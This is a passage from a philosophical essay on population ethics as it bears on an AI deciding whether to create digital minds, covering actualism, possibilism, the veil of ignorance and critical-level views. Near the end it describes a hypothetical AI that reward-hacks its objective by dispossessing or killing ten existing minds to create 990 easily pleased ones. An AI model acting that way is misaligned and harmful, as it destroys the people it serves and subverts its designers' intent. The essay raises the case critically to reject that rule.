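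Most people still think the waste is wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off, and the problem is to explain why. Lawlor quotes Parfit's suggestion that the objection must appeal partly to the possible people who would have lived if we had chosen differently.

The same puzzle arises in any procedure for consulting future people. Each of Tännsjö's two populations, for example, approved of the policy that created it. If people judge a policy by their own interests, those it creates are very likely to approve of it. But someone whose parents met because of a war can still condemn the war on other grounds.

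### Four rules and twenty minds

There are four simple rules for whose interests count when a decision affects who exists. Presentism counts those alive now. Necessitarianism counts those who will exist whatever we choose. Actualism counts those who do or will in fact exist, and possibilism counts everyone who could exist under any of the options. Philosophers mostly use these rules to decide whose welfare matters, but the rules can also determine who has standing.

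Suppose ten humans are alive and the AI must decide whether to create twenty digital minds. All preferences are equally strong. In one version, the humans oppose creating the twenty by 6 to 4, but the twenty would be glad to exist. In the other, the humans favour creating them by 6 to 4, but the twenty would wish they had not been created.

| Rule | Humans oppose creation, the twenty would be glad | Humans favour creation, the twenty would be sorry |
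|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Don't create, 6 to 4 | Create, 6 to 4 |
| Necessitarianism | Don't create, 6 to 4 | Create, 6 to 4 |
| Actualism, if the AI creates them | Creating was right, 24 to 6 | Creating was wrong, 24 to 6 |
| Actualism, if it doesn't | Not creating was right, 6 to 4 | Not creating was wrong, 6 to 4 |
| Possibilism | Create, 24 to 6 | Don't create, 24 to 6 |

Presentism and necessitarianism agree here only because every mind that is sure to exist is already alive. Suppose five other digital minds will start running next week whatever the AI decides, and all five want the glad twenty created for company. Creation then wins 9 to 6 under necessitarianism but still loses 6 to 4 under presentism. The difference between the two views shrinks again over longer periods, if Tännsjö is right that the existence of almost everyone in the distant future depends on what we do.

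Both rules do badly if the twenty would regret being created, because the AI creates them anyway and their objection doesn't count. Yudkowsky gives standing only to living humans, so the twenty are protected only if those humans care about them. Moret's proposal has the same gap when the decision is made, because future beings gain standing only once they exist. The twenty could then vote for better conditions or for an end to their lives, but it would be too late to vote against being created.

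Possibilism gives weight to the objection, and its list of who counts, like that of Goodin's rule for possibly affected people, doesn't depend on the result. However, it also lets the twenty glad minds overrule a human majority before any of those minds exist.

Actualism gives a clear answer less often than it might seem to. Let d be the size of the humans' majority (here 2) and n the number of new minds, who all agree with each other. If the new minds want what the human majority wants, only one option passes the consistency test. If they disagree but n is smaller than d, the human majority still wins and again only one option passes. The trouble comes when they disagree and

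0 < d < n.

Then both options pass if the new minds would be glad, and neither passes if they would be sorry. Actualism therefore settles the matter only when the newcomers agree with the humans or are too few to outvote them. This is also the condition under which the first list decides the last one when there is majority voting on chimpanzees and other newcomers who want to stay. When both options pass, the ten humans and the thirty minds are each a self-confirming base, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

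Strength of preference also matters. If each of the twenty cares s times as much as a human does, the condition becomes d < n × s, so the twenty stop mattering only when s is below 0.1.

### Why count only actual people?

Despite these results, actualism is attractive mainly because it seems to explain the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer describes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* as the view that morality requires us not to create miserable people but doesn't require us to create happy ones. Thornley's natural explanation is that a person with a bad life can complain that you created her, but someone you never created can't complain.

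According to Gustafsson's *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024), W. V. Quine had a different reason for counting only the interests of actual people, including future ones. He wanted to avoid recognizing unactual possibilities at all.

Actualism captures the asymmetry only partly, because it makes the permissibility of creating a miserable mind depend on whether the mind is created. Suppose the AI could create one such mind and no living person cares either way. If the AI creates it, the mind exists and has a complaint, so the AI has acted wrongly. If the AI doesn't create it, the AI has acted rightly, but under actualism creating the mind would also have been permissible, since no actual person is affected.

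### Options that condemn themselves

Caspar Hare used a case like the sorry twenty against actualism in *Voices from Another World* (2007), and Bax retells it in *What is Moral Actualism?* (2023). Kate must create either Jack or Jane. Each would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist, and Kate doesn't mind which she creates. If she creates Jack, then under actualism only she and Jack count. Creating Jane would have been better for Jack and no worse for Kate, so Kate has done wrong. By the same argument, she would also do wrong by creating Jane. She therefore knows before choosing that whichever option she takes will be wrong and the other will have been right.

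Hare points out that an actualist can't say Kate may take either option because they are equally bad. To excuse creating Jack, Kate would have to mention how bad the alternative would have been for Jane. But Jane doesn't exist, and actualism holds that the interests of people who never exist don't count.

The sorry twenty are in one respect a better test of actualism than Kate's case. Some people will feel that Kate's situation is simply tragic, and that it isn't a flaw in a moral theory if no option there comes out as good. With the sorry twenty, the AI has a fairly decent option, which is to leave them uncreated. Under actualism, even that is wrong, because six of the ten humans wanted them.

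Hare's own view, as he summarizes it, is that we should sometimes judge an act by how things would have gone for whoever would have been in a person's place, even if that someone never exists. He therefore gives up the premise that only actual people matter. This helps with the wasted resources, because people with more resources could have lived in the twenty-second century instead. It seems to help less with the twenty minds, because if the AI creates nobody, no one is in their place, so there is no one to compare.

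Hare also distinguishes the view he attacks, strong actualism, which judges every option by the people who in fact exist, from weak actualism, which judges each option by the people who would exist if the agent took it. Under weak actualism, thirty minds always judge creating the twenty and ten always judge not creating them, so the verdicts no longer shift with what the AI does. With the glad twenty, both options are permissible. With the sorry twenty, both are wrong, so the AI still has no acceptable option.

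### Can an act be right because someone does it?

Hare's case raises the more general question of whether an act's rightness may depend on its being done. Philosophers call such dependence normative variance, a name that Erik Carlson (1995) credits to Wlodek Rabinowicz. John Broome considers such variance quite implausible. Carlson and Krister Bykvist raise a more specific worry, which Spencer sets out and tries to answer in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021).

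The worry is that a theory with normative variance can't guide anyone. To find out whether an act is right, you would first have to know whether you are going to do it. But if you already know you will, you have nothing left to deliberate about, and if you know you won't, the act is no longer a serious possibility. An AI following actualism would have the same difficulty, since it would have to predict its own choice before it could tell which minds to count.

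Bykvist defends the possibility of normative variance elsewhere in the same paper. He rejects a theory under which you would do wrong whatever you did, a situation he describes as "damned if you do, damned if you don't".

Spencer builds his view on a similar distinction. An option is "attractively permissible" if it is permissible only when it is chosen, and "elusively permissible" if it is permissible only when something else is chosen. Under strong actualism, leaving a happy person uncreated is attractively permissible and creating a miserable one is elusively permissible. Spencer accepts that an option can be attractively permissible but denies that one can be elusively permissible.

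He argues that a fact can permit you to do something only if it still holds when you do it. The fact that no miserable person exists can't permit the AI to create one, because creating one would make that fact false. He finds the same pattern in beliefs. Your record might suggest that you would make a good politician, but believing this would be strong evidence that you wouldn't. It seems wrong to say that your record entitles you to the belief.

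The fact need not also hold if you do something else. Spencer gives the example of someone choosing between a town and a city. If she moves to the city, she will come to prefer cities, but if she moves to the town, she will be indifferent between the two. Moving to the town is then reasonable only if she does it. This seems odd at first but not absurd. In such cases, Spencer thinks the agent has deliberated enough once she has ruled out every option that would be wrong if chosen. She can then pick any remaining option without a further reason to favor it.

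### Two ways to keep actualism

Spencer's version of strong actualism has three premises. The first is that an option is better because it is better for actual people. The second is that a happy life is better for the person living it than never existing, and a miserable life is worse. The third is that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest value. Spencer gives up the third premise. Under his replacement, stable actualism, if at least one option is best both for the people who actually exist and for those who would exist if we took it, only such options are permissible.

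Spencer largely sets aside conflicts between people's interests, so applying his view to the twenty minds means adding up preferences as before. When the twenty would be glad, the result is unchanged, and whichever option the AI takes is the one it was obliged to take. When the twenty would be sorry, no option passes both tests, so stable actualism gives no verdict.

Spencer offers two ways to supply the missing answer. Under "hardline" actualism, every option is wrong. Under "hierarchical" actualism, the right choice is the option with the least regret, where an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best alternative for the people who would exist if it were taken. If we measure regret by the margin of votes, creating the sorry twenty has a regret of 24 − 6 = 18 and not creating them has a regret of 6 − 4 = 2, so the AI should not create them.

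This answer is sensible, but it depends on the number of sorry minds. If there were only three, creating them would have a regret of 7 − 6 = 1 and not creating them a regret of 2, so the AI should create them. Under possibilism, the vote would be 7 to 6 against creating them. The two views disagree whenever the number of sorry minds is greater than the margin by which the humans favor creating them but less than twice that margin.

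Cohen (2020), in *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry*, keeps actualism as an account of what is objectively right but drops the requirement that the agent be able to use it directly. Because we don't know which world is actual until we have chosen, he thinks we should aim at what is subjectively right, by maximizing our act's expected permissibility in the world it produces. Creating a miserable child, unlike not creating a happy one, makes it likely that some actual person is worse off than she could have been.

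On Cohen's view, wrongness comes in degrees. If the margin of votes measures the degree, the AI expects to do much less wrong by leaving the sorry twenty uncreated, and it may either create the glad twenty or not. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, accept that this may give useful guidance, but are still troubled that the agent knows her act will be objectively wrong. How much this matters probably depends on what one wants from the theory. Cohen's view gives an AI the decision it needs, but someone who wants to know which decision is right may find it unsatisfying that the answer changes after the decision.

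| View | The twenty would be glad | The twenty would be sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Strong actualism | Whichever option is taken is required | Whichever option is taken is wrong |
| Weak actualism | Both are permissible | Both are wrong |
| Stable actualism, hardline | Whichever option is taken is required | Both are wrong |
| Stable actualism, hierarchical | Whichever option is taken is required | Don't create them |
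| Cohen | Either is subjectively permissible | Don't create them |

Bax instead rejects the premise that future people count before they exist. She compares it to owing loyalty to a future partner, which most people think you don't owe before you meet. On this view only Kate counts in Hare's case, and since she doesn't mind which child she has, she may create either Jack or Jane. Bax adds that present people can still hold themselves to doing what is best for future generations. But future people would then have no standing of their own, only present people who might care about them. This is presentism again, so six humans out of ten could still choose to create the sorry twenty.

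None of the actualist replies solves the non-identity problem either. If the AI must create either Joy or a different, less happy person, whom Spencer calls Lesserjoy, both strong and stable actualism imply that it is obliged to create whichever one it creates. Spencer accepts this. He argues that anyone who had created Lesserjoy should be glad of it afterwards and not wish they had created Joy instead. He also thinks it would be puzzling if leaving Joy uncreated and creating Lesserjoy were each permissible but doing both were not. This is still a serious drawback for designers, because actualism would permit an AI with room for twenty digital minds to choose twenty dull lives over twenty wonderful ones.

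### The parent trap

Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that every theory of this kind so far fails because of a problem that arises only when there are three options. Suppose Wilma could stay childless. She could instead have a daughter, Pebbles, who would be miserable because of a genetic disease but would meet Wilma's emotional needs. Or she could first take a cure that would burden her greatly, and then have a happy Pebbles.

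| Wilma's choice | Wilma's well-being | Pebbles's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | Never exists | 10 |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and she would have been better off with a miserable Pebbles (12 against 10), so staying childless is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both of them count, and the cure would have given a higher total (12 against 11), so this is wrong too. The only permissible option left is to have Pebbles and give her the cure. Wilma is therefore obliged to have a happy child and lose 8 units of well-being, just because she could also have had a child and treated her badly. Strong actualism, weak actualism and both of Spencer's completions all have this implication.

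This contradicts the half of the asymmetry that says we needn't create happy people. The theories give the same verdicts when someone else chooses for Wilma, as a volition procedure would, so the problem isn't only about her right to put herself first. If we replace Wilma with humanity and Pebbles with a population of digital workers, the AI could have to create the workers and make humanity much worse off, although humanity would have been happy if it had done neither. An ordinary couple seldom has all three options, but a superintelligence with spare computing power would nearly always have something like them, because it could usually exploit new minds to benefit existing ones.

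Campbell and Kaczmarek test two repairs of stable actualism. One permits every option when none is stably best. The other permits only options that are beaten by an option which is itself beaten, so Wilma may stay childless because the better alternative for her is impermissible. Both give Wilma a permissible option. But if her only options are to stay childless or to create someone with a hellish life for a slight benefit to herself, both repairs permit her to create that person, provided she does so. They would also permit the AI to create the sorry twenty.

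Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that someone may find a workable version of the view that only actual people count, and they don't claim that the rival theories are better overall. Gustafsson objects more directly, giving a case in which the view prescribes choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter.

We might give up the asymmetry itself. Campbell and Kaczmarek mention an experiment by Dean Spears (2020) in which most participants reported intuitions that conflict with it, although Jonas Aaron disputes that the design tested those intuitions properly. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), a response to Spencer, Richard Yetter Chappell thinks we do have reason to create good lives, and he attributes our sense that existing people come first to a modest partiality towards them. We can express this partiality by giving each of the twenty a weight w below 1. In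 both versions of the case, the twenty decide the result if 20w is greater than 2, which requires w to be above 0.1. A modest partiality would therefore give the possibilist answer here.

### Someone who never exists has no preferences

Possibilism has the advantage of giving one stable answer in each version. But twenty of the votes in its 24 to 6 result come from minds who will never exist, and so will never want anything, if the AI decides against them. In that case, it is hard to say whose preference the AI would be ignoring.

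A stricter form of the objection, applied to welfare, is that never existing can't be better for a person than her actual life, however miserable she is. Suppose a world without her were better for her. Then, by a principle that Broome, Bykvist and Parfit accept, it would still have been better for her if it had been the real world. But she wouldn't exist in that world, and nothing can be better for someone who doesn't exist, so the supposition is false.

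Spencer rejects the principle. An actual person can prefer a world in which she never existed, even though she would have had no preferences there, and he thinks such a world can likewise be better for her. This seems right, because if the sorry twenty exist, they can truthfully say that they would rather not exist, and their wish makes sense.

Spencer's reply is less helpful for the glad twenty. Each group would hold its wish only if created, but creation would satisfy the glad twenty's wish to exist and frustrate the sorry twenty's wish not to. If we exclude every preference that nobody would hold, the possibilist count is 24 to 6 for creating the glad twenty in a world where the AI does so, and 6 to 4 against in a world where it doesn't. Actualism gives the same counts, so the objection, taken strictly, turns possibilism into actualism. It also removes the AI's best reason for not creating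 the sorry twenty, since if they are never created, there is nobody whose wish it respected.

A possibilist can answer that the votes are predictions of what the twenty would want if the AI made them, not reports of what they want now. We rely on such predictions when we say that people shouldn't conceive a child who would live in constant pain, and the reason is still a good one if they take the advice and the child never exists. If predicted misery counts against creating a mind, anyone who denies that predicted gladness counts in favour needs a further argument.

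Thornley's point about complaints suggests such an argument. Suppose the AI counts only the complaints people would have under each option and takes the option with fewer. With the glad twenty, six humans would complain if the twenty were created and four if they weren't, so the AI doesn't create them. With the sorry twenty, 24 would complain if the twenty were created and six if they weren't, so the AI doesn't create them either. This matches what many people think about both versions.

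The problem appears with larger groups. If the AI could create a million minds, all but one of whom would be glad to exist, and the living didn't mind either way, creating them would produce one complaint and not creating them would produce none, so the AI would have to refuse. Weighing complaints by strength wouldn't help, because any complaint outweighs none, and almost any large future population would include someone with a justified complaint.

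Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest another way around the objection, for people who doubt that existing can be better or worse for anyone. We can compare sums of well-being instead of asking what is better for a person. A happy person's life adds to the sum whether or not it would have been worse for her never to exist. This removes the puzzle about absent voters, but the AI would then be applying a value for new lives that somebody had to give it, rather than finding out what the twenty want.

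Even when the votes are only predictions, the total of 24 to 6 is definite only because the example offers the AI a single batch of twenty. Suppose the hardware could run any one of several different batches, each of which would be glad to exist. A plain possibilist count includes them all, though at most one batch will ever run, so the humans' share depends on how many minds the designers thought of. The ten humans have a third of the votes with one batch on the list, a fifth with two, and about 0.5% with a hundred, even though the AI has created no one. Some philosophers would instead ask what possible people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they will exist, and a designer might prefer to add minds a few at a time.

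## Counting possible minds: the veil of ignorance and the value of a new life

Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose between possible worlds knowing what everyone's life would be like in each, but not which life would be theirs. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to care about everybody. John Rawls coined the phrase in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas, 2016) traces the idea back to the economists William Vickrey (1945) and John Harsanyi (1953).

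The veil of ignorance seems to suit decisions about possible minds. In a possibilist count, the twenty minds who would be glad to exist all vote for their own creation. A participant behind the veil doesn't know whether she is one of those twenty or one of the ten living humans, so she has to consider the humans' reasons for refusing to create the new minds as well as her own chance of a life.

### Why Rawls kept possible people out

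Rawls's participants don't know how far their society has developed, but they know that they are all alive at the same time. He thought it would "stretch fantasy too far" to imagine an assembly of everyone who will ever live, or of everyone who could. According to *Justice and Future Generations*, he wanted people to be able to take up the participants' point of view at any time by reasoning under the same restrictions, and an assembly of all generations would make that harder. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, find no clear-cut reason in his work for limiting the assembly to people alive at the same time. If the only difficulty is imagining a larger assembly, it needn't stop a superintelligence, which could model a very large one.

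Leaving out other generations also creates a problem. Mogensen explains in *The good news about just saving* that participants who know they are contemporaries have no selfish reason to save for their successors, because earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the participants agree on can change that. Rawls therefore assumes that each participant cares about someone in the next generation. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that people might then use up resources for their children's sake and leave their grandchildren poor. Concern could instead pass down the line, with a grandfather caring about his son and the son about his daughter. But future people would still count only because someone cared about them, so they would have no standing of their own in a volition procedure.

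Including future people directly in the original position may not work either. *The Intergenerational Original Position* (2017) considers three possible groups of participants: contemporaries, actual people from various generations, and all possible people. It argues that no plausible choice of participants both avoids the non-identity problem and yields acceptable principles without contradictions or conflicts with the rest of Rawls's theory.

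### Ten people at 10 or thirty at 5

Suppose world A contains ten people, each with a welfare of 10. World B contains the same ten and twenty others, all with a welfare of 5. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

A participant who is sure to exist expects 10 in A and 5 in B, so she chooses A. She would always choose the world with the higher average, even if it had far fewer people. In Thomas's example, she prefers a world with one person at 100 to a world with a hundred people at 99. Rawls agreed that people behind the veil would favour average over total welfare, but he preferred maximin, the rule of choosing the world whose worst-off person is better off. A participant following maximin would also choose A.

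Gregory Kavka objected in *Rawls on average and total utility* (1975) that assuming participants are sure to exist builds in "a (possibly justifiable) bias in favor of those already existing". He gave each participant an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either world, and valued non-existence at zero. There are thirty such people, so a participant has a one in three chance of existing in A, and A's expected value to her is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. In B she is sure to exist and gets 5, so she chooses B.

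These values are the total welfare of each world, 100 and 150, divided by thirty. Kavka's version of the veil therefore favours total welfare. Henry Sidgwick defended that standard in the nineteenth century. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he says population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible.

Under Kavka's rule, adding more possible people doesn't change the choice. With a thousand possible people, 970 of whom exist in neither world, A would be worth 0.1 and B 0.15, so B would still be the better choice. Maximin is much less stable. With thirty possible people, the worst outcome in A is non-existence, valued at zero, and the worst in B is 5, so maximin switches to B. Adding one person who exists in neither world makes the worst outcome zero in both, so the worlds tie.

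It is odd to imagine someone wondering whether she exists. Kavka suggested that she could choose for a client who might not exist, as we do for our possible descendants. Thomas roughly agrees but thinks we can drop the chooser and ask which chances would be better for an individual.

R. M. Hare (not the Caspar Hare who criticised actualism) argued for including possible people without a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he reasoned that if I am glad to exist, I endorse my parents' having created me, other things being equal. Since moral judgements must apply to all similar cases, I must also endorse creating other people like me.

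The argument depends on what I am glad about. If I'm glad that the world contains a life like mine, it seems to follow that I should favour more such lives. But I might be glad that I exist rather than someone equally fortunate, which gives me no obvious reason to be especially glad that a stranger exists. Even if the argument works, it applies only when other things are equal. In B they aren't, because the original ten lose half their welfare.

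In *Genethics*, David Heyd (1992) describes his long-standing scepticism about extending ethical theory to "genesis choices", which are choices about creating people. He denies that potential people have moral status, so on his view only the original ten matter, and they do better in A. *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* raises a related objection to Sumner's 1978 attempt to extend the veil to possible people. Sumner's approach requires us to think that people benefit from coming into existence, which the paper rejects.

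### What a chance of not existing is worth

The choice between A and B therefore depends on how we treat someone's chance of never existing. Thomas argues that this question is hard to avoid, because the veil follows from three principles that don't mention a veil.

Suppose Ann has welfare x and Bob has welfare y. Thomas first claims that it doesn't matter morally who has which, so tossing a coin to decide would be just as good. He then compares this with a coin toss that gives them both x on heads and y on tails. Ann and Bob each have the same chances under either toss, so he treats the two tosses as equally good. But under the second toss, Ann and Bob always have the same welfare as each other. His third principle is that such an arrangement is exactly as good overall as it is for each of them. We can therefore judge the original world by how good an equal chance of x and y would be for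 one person.

An egalitarian may object that the second coin toss is better than the first because it guarantees equality. Thomas replies that, if so, it would presumably still be better after we made both its outcomes slightly worse for Ann and Bob. We would then prefer an arrangement that gave each of them worse prospects.

If Bob doesn't exist in one of the worlds, we need to know how good it is for a person to have a 50% chance of a life and a 50% chance of never existing. Thomas describes three main answers.

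| View | How to treat a chance of not existing | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparativism | Give non-existence a value and include it | Depends on the value |
| Conditionalism | Consider only what happens if the person exists | A |
| Strong non-comparativism | Refuse to compare sure existence with a chance of non-existence | Neither is better |

The third answer is nearly useless to an AI deciding how many minds to create. Thomas shows that, when combined with the veil of ignorance, this answer lets us compare worlds only if they have the same expected population.

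To help decide between the others, he imagines that you could incubate a frozen embryo, which would become a child called Jill. In this version, she will have a welfare of 6 if you incubate it for certain. If you toss a coin, she will have a welfare of 10 on heads and never exist on tails. If non-existence counts as zero, Jill's expected welfare is 5 with the coin toss and 6 without it. Thomas and many others still feel that the coin toss is better for her, because she will have a better life if she exists at all, and this intuition favours conditionalism.

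However, conditionalism leads to the average view, whose results Thomas finds problematic. One problem is that it can recommend creating miserable people. If ten people have a welfare of −10, adding ten more at −5 raises the average to −7.5. The new people's lives are worse than nothing, but a participant who is sure to exist would choose to create them. This seems to me a stronger objection to conditionalism than the coin toss is to comparativism, because someone might have the intuition about Jill just by forgetting to consider what happens on tails.

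### A threshold for new lives

Comparativists still have to say what non-existence is worth. Critical-level utilitarianism, developed by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, sets a welfare level c that a life must exceed to make the world better. A person with welfare w adds w − c, and the value of a world is the sum of these amounts for everyone in it. Thomas shows that the veil leads to the same view if participants value non-existence at c.

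| Critical level | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 30 × 5 = 150 | B |
| c = 2.5 | 10 × 7.5 = 75 | 30 × 2.5 = 75 | Equal |
| c = 6 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 30 × −1 = −30 | A |

As with Campbell and Kaczmarek's sums of well-being, someone can accept a critical level while denying that anyone benefits from coming into existence.

Setting c above zero avoids the repugnant conclusion in its original form, because lives barely worth living no longer add to the total. But at c = 6, the thirty people in B make the world worse than an empty one, although each has a life worth living. Creating one person in agony, with a welfare of −20, would lower the total by only 26, so it would be better than creating those thirty.

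Parfit later tried to avoid such trade-offs. As Thomas describes his view, every life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish as more are added, but no number of much poorer lives can outweigh many excellent ones. Thomas objects by comparing a certainty of a huge population of poor lives with a gamble that will almost certainly produce a tenth as many, but has a tiny chance of producing the excellent lives. If the certainty is better when that chance is one in a hundred, the excellent lives can't be worth infinitely more than the extra poor ones. Since the value added by each poor life doesn't diminish, enough of them will outweigh the excellent ones.

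For a superintelligence, c could determine how many minds ever exist. Suppose it has 10,000 units of computing power to divide equally among new minds, and each mind's welfare is the square root of the units it gets, so extra units help less and less. For c above zero, the best number of minds is 2,500 ÷ c², rounded if necessary, as long as this is at least one.

| Rule | Minds created | Welfare of each |
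|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | 100 |
| c = 5 | 100 | 10 |
| c = 1 | 2,500 | 2 |
| c = 0.1 | 250,000 | 0.2 |
| c = 0 | As many as possible | Close to 0 |

Halving c quadruples the population. The square root is arbitrary, but the same pattern appears whenever spreading resources more thinly increases total welfare. Possible minds can't settle the value of c by voting, because the AI would first have to decide how much weight to give those who might never exist.

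### Someone has to describe a possible mind

So far, every participant has wanted only a good life for herself. One chooser could therefore represent them all, and on Kavka's rule, adding people who exist in neither world made no difference. But a volition procedure is based on what minds want, which may include things that have nothing to do with their own welfare.

R. M. Hare's theory faced the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of preferences about what one's neighbours eat and the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a big funeral. Hare was inclined to count all preferences. Designers could instead count only what each mind wants for its own experiences, but then the AI would mainly need a theory of welfare and a value for c, and would have little need to extrapolate anyone's wider views about the future.

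If wider wishes do count, the choice of participants matters again. Arrhenius and Andersson draw a similar distinction between theories of justice. Some start from facts that hold for every society, so any one person could reason their way to the same principles. Others start from beliefs that the participants share, so the principles can change with the participants.

Yudkowsky's AI begins with Fred's brain, but a merely possible mind has no brain to examine. Someone must describe the mind, including what it wants, or write a rule for generating such descriptions. *A Value or an Obligation?* finds a related gap in Rawls, who never directly addresses the identity of possible people. The paper concludes that the conditions for including them can't be fully determined.

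Many descriptions of minds also have an opposite. For each of Tomasik's paperclip lovers, someone could describe a mind that wants as few paperclips as possible. This doesn't work for every wish, since a creature that wanted to avoid food and run towards predators would soon die. Wishes about distant galaxies are much easier to reverse because a mind's survival rarely depends on them.

Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about the future, and the AI includes one possible mind for each combination of answers. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minds, who split 512 to 512 on every question. On one of the questions, the ten living humans favour X over Y by 7 to 3. With the possible minds included, X wins by 519 to 515. The margin is still 4, so if the AI adds up votes, the living decide the outcome. But X's share falls from 70% to about 50.2%, so if the AI acts only when one side has two-thirds of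 the votes, it does nothing.

A slight imbalance can change this result. If 500,003 of a million possible minds favour Y, their net vote for Y is 6, which outweighs the humans' margin of 4. The imbalance comes from which descriptions the AI includes and how much weight it gives them, so no survey of possible minds could show whether it is correct.

### Equal, simple or likely minds

If every possible mind gets equal weight, which seems fairest, the result depends on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose outcome X leaves a galaxy empty and outcome Y fills it with life. One programmer describes two possible minds, one that prefers X and one that prefers Y. Another describes one mind that prefers X and nine that each want a different kind of life there but prefer any kind to none. Y now gets nine votes out of ten, although the programmers may agree about every fact.

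Equal weights also fail if there are infinitely many possible minds, because a finite total can't be shared equally among them. If each mind gets the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. Thomas assumes that only finitely many people matter in any one choice, which is reasonable for most human decisions. But a designer who wants to include every possible mind can't make that assumption without saying which minds to leave out.

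Weighting minds by simplicity avoids this problem. The AI could halve a mind's weight for every extra bit, or binary digit, needed to describe it. With a suitable code, the weights have a finite total even if the list of minds never ends. But this favours minds with simple goals over minds as complicated as ours. A mind whose description is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight, and describing a human mind would presumably take far more than ten extra bits.

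The weights also depend on the language used to describe the minds. If the language has a word for paperclips but needs twenty extra bits to define staples, a mind that wants paperclips gets about a million times the weight of an otherwise identical mind that wants staples. That difference could easily decide a vote, even if twenty bits is a tiny fraction of each description's length.

A third option is to weight each mind by its chance of existing. This gives little weight to bizarre minds that nobody is likely to create, and more to future humans. But many of those chances depend on what the AI decides. If the AI uses the chances that would result from its own choice, it has the same problem as the actualist, because it must predict its decision before it knows whom to count.

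The AI could instead weight each possible mind by its chance of existing if the AI did nothing. The list would then be definite, but it would favour the minds that parents, companies and governments were already likely to create. Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies would build a million digital workers who want more computing power for industry, and a 1% chance that they would build a million who want less. The first group would get a total weight of 600,000 and the second 10,000, so the companies' plans would decide the vote before the AI extrapolated anyone.

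| Weighting | Minds it favours | What designers must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Kinds with many separate descriptions | How to divide up the possibilities |
| By simplicity | Minds with short descriptions | The language of the descriptions |
| By likelihood of existing | Minds that someone already plans to create | What would happen without the AI |

Any base is a weighting over possible minds. "Everyone alive", for example, gives each living human a weight of 1 and every other possible mind a weight of 0. Designers who include every possible mind still have to choose a base, because they have to set the weights, and there are far more ways to do that than there are defensible lists of living groups.

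At least one wish, a sufferer's wish for its own suffering to stop, may be impossible to reverse. R. M. Hare distinguished pain, to which someone can be indifferent, from suffering, which always includes some desire to escape it. If he was right, every possible mind that suffers wants its suffering to stop, at least to some extent. Possible sufferers would therefore count against suffering under any weighting that included them. Minds that wanted suffering to exist could still outweigh them if the weighting favoured those minds. A designer could guard against that by forbidding the AI to create suffering minds, which wouldn't require weighting the wishes of any possible mind.

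## Procedures that create the minds they then count

Designers who don't want to give weight to possible minds can have the AI count minds only once they exist. But a superintelligence could create minds very quickly, so what it did in one round would determine which minds counted in the next. Moret considers two rules for handling this feedback and rejects one.

### Satisfying whoever exists afterwards

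Under the rejected rule, the AI takes the action that would best fulfil the extrapolated volitions of everyone it expects to exist afterwards. This seems generous to future minds, because they count in the decision that creates them. It also avoids the problem of options that create a population that would reject them, since the AI scores each option by how satisfied the resulting population would be.

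The AI can raise its score by choosing which minds exist. Suppose there are ten minds, each with a satisfaction of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI could take away everything they care about, leaving them at 0, and use the resources to create 990 easily pleased minds at 1. Average satisfaction would rise from 0.5 to 990 ÷ 1,000 = 0.99, and total satisfaction from 5 to 990.

The AI ruins the ten only when the resources they use would add more to the score elsewhere. If it could create the 990 and still keep the ten at 0.5, it would do so, because the average would be 0.995 instead of 0.99. Let k be the number of new minds it could create while keeping the ten at 0.5. An AI that maximises the average ruins the ten if k is below 490, so keeping them would have to use the resources needed for more than 500 new minds. An AI that maximises the total ruins them if k is below 985, so the resources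 needed for six new minds are enough.

Killing the ten would raise the average even further, to exactly 1, because the rule counts only those who exist afterwards.

Moret calls this reward hacking, meaning that the AI gets a high score in a way its designers never wanted. Very easily pleased minds seem possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. A designer might refuse to count such silly preferences, as some philosophers refuse to count an obsession with counting blades of grass. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that virtual reality could also satisfy a mind that wanted love, knowledge and achievement with few resources, so this filter would probably not save the ten.

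### Asking only those who are already here

Under Moret's own rule, the AI does at each moment what would best fulfil the combined volitions of the sentient beings that exist at that moment. If its action creates new ones, it adds them to the base before it acts again. The 990 therefore have no say in whether the AI creates them, and the ten would presumably refuse. Moret adds that the extrapolated members would know that any minds they created would soon join the base, so they would avoid creating a crowd that could take over.

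This seems to close the loophole, but it lets the present members decide which minds are created later. A majority can still protect the outcome it prefers, as it could when voting on whom to admit. Suppose the ten favour X over Y by 7 to 3, and the AI could create twenty minds with wonderful lives who would swing the vote to Y by 23 to 7. The seven can refuse to have them created, or they can have the AI create twenty others, with equally wonderful lives, who favour X, so that X wins by 27 to 3.

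Some people would defend the refusal. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh those of humans. On many other views, never creating such beings would waste most of the value the future could have. Moret's rule leaves this disagreement to whoever is in the base when the question comes up.

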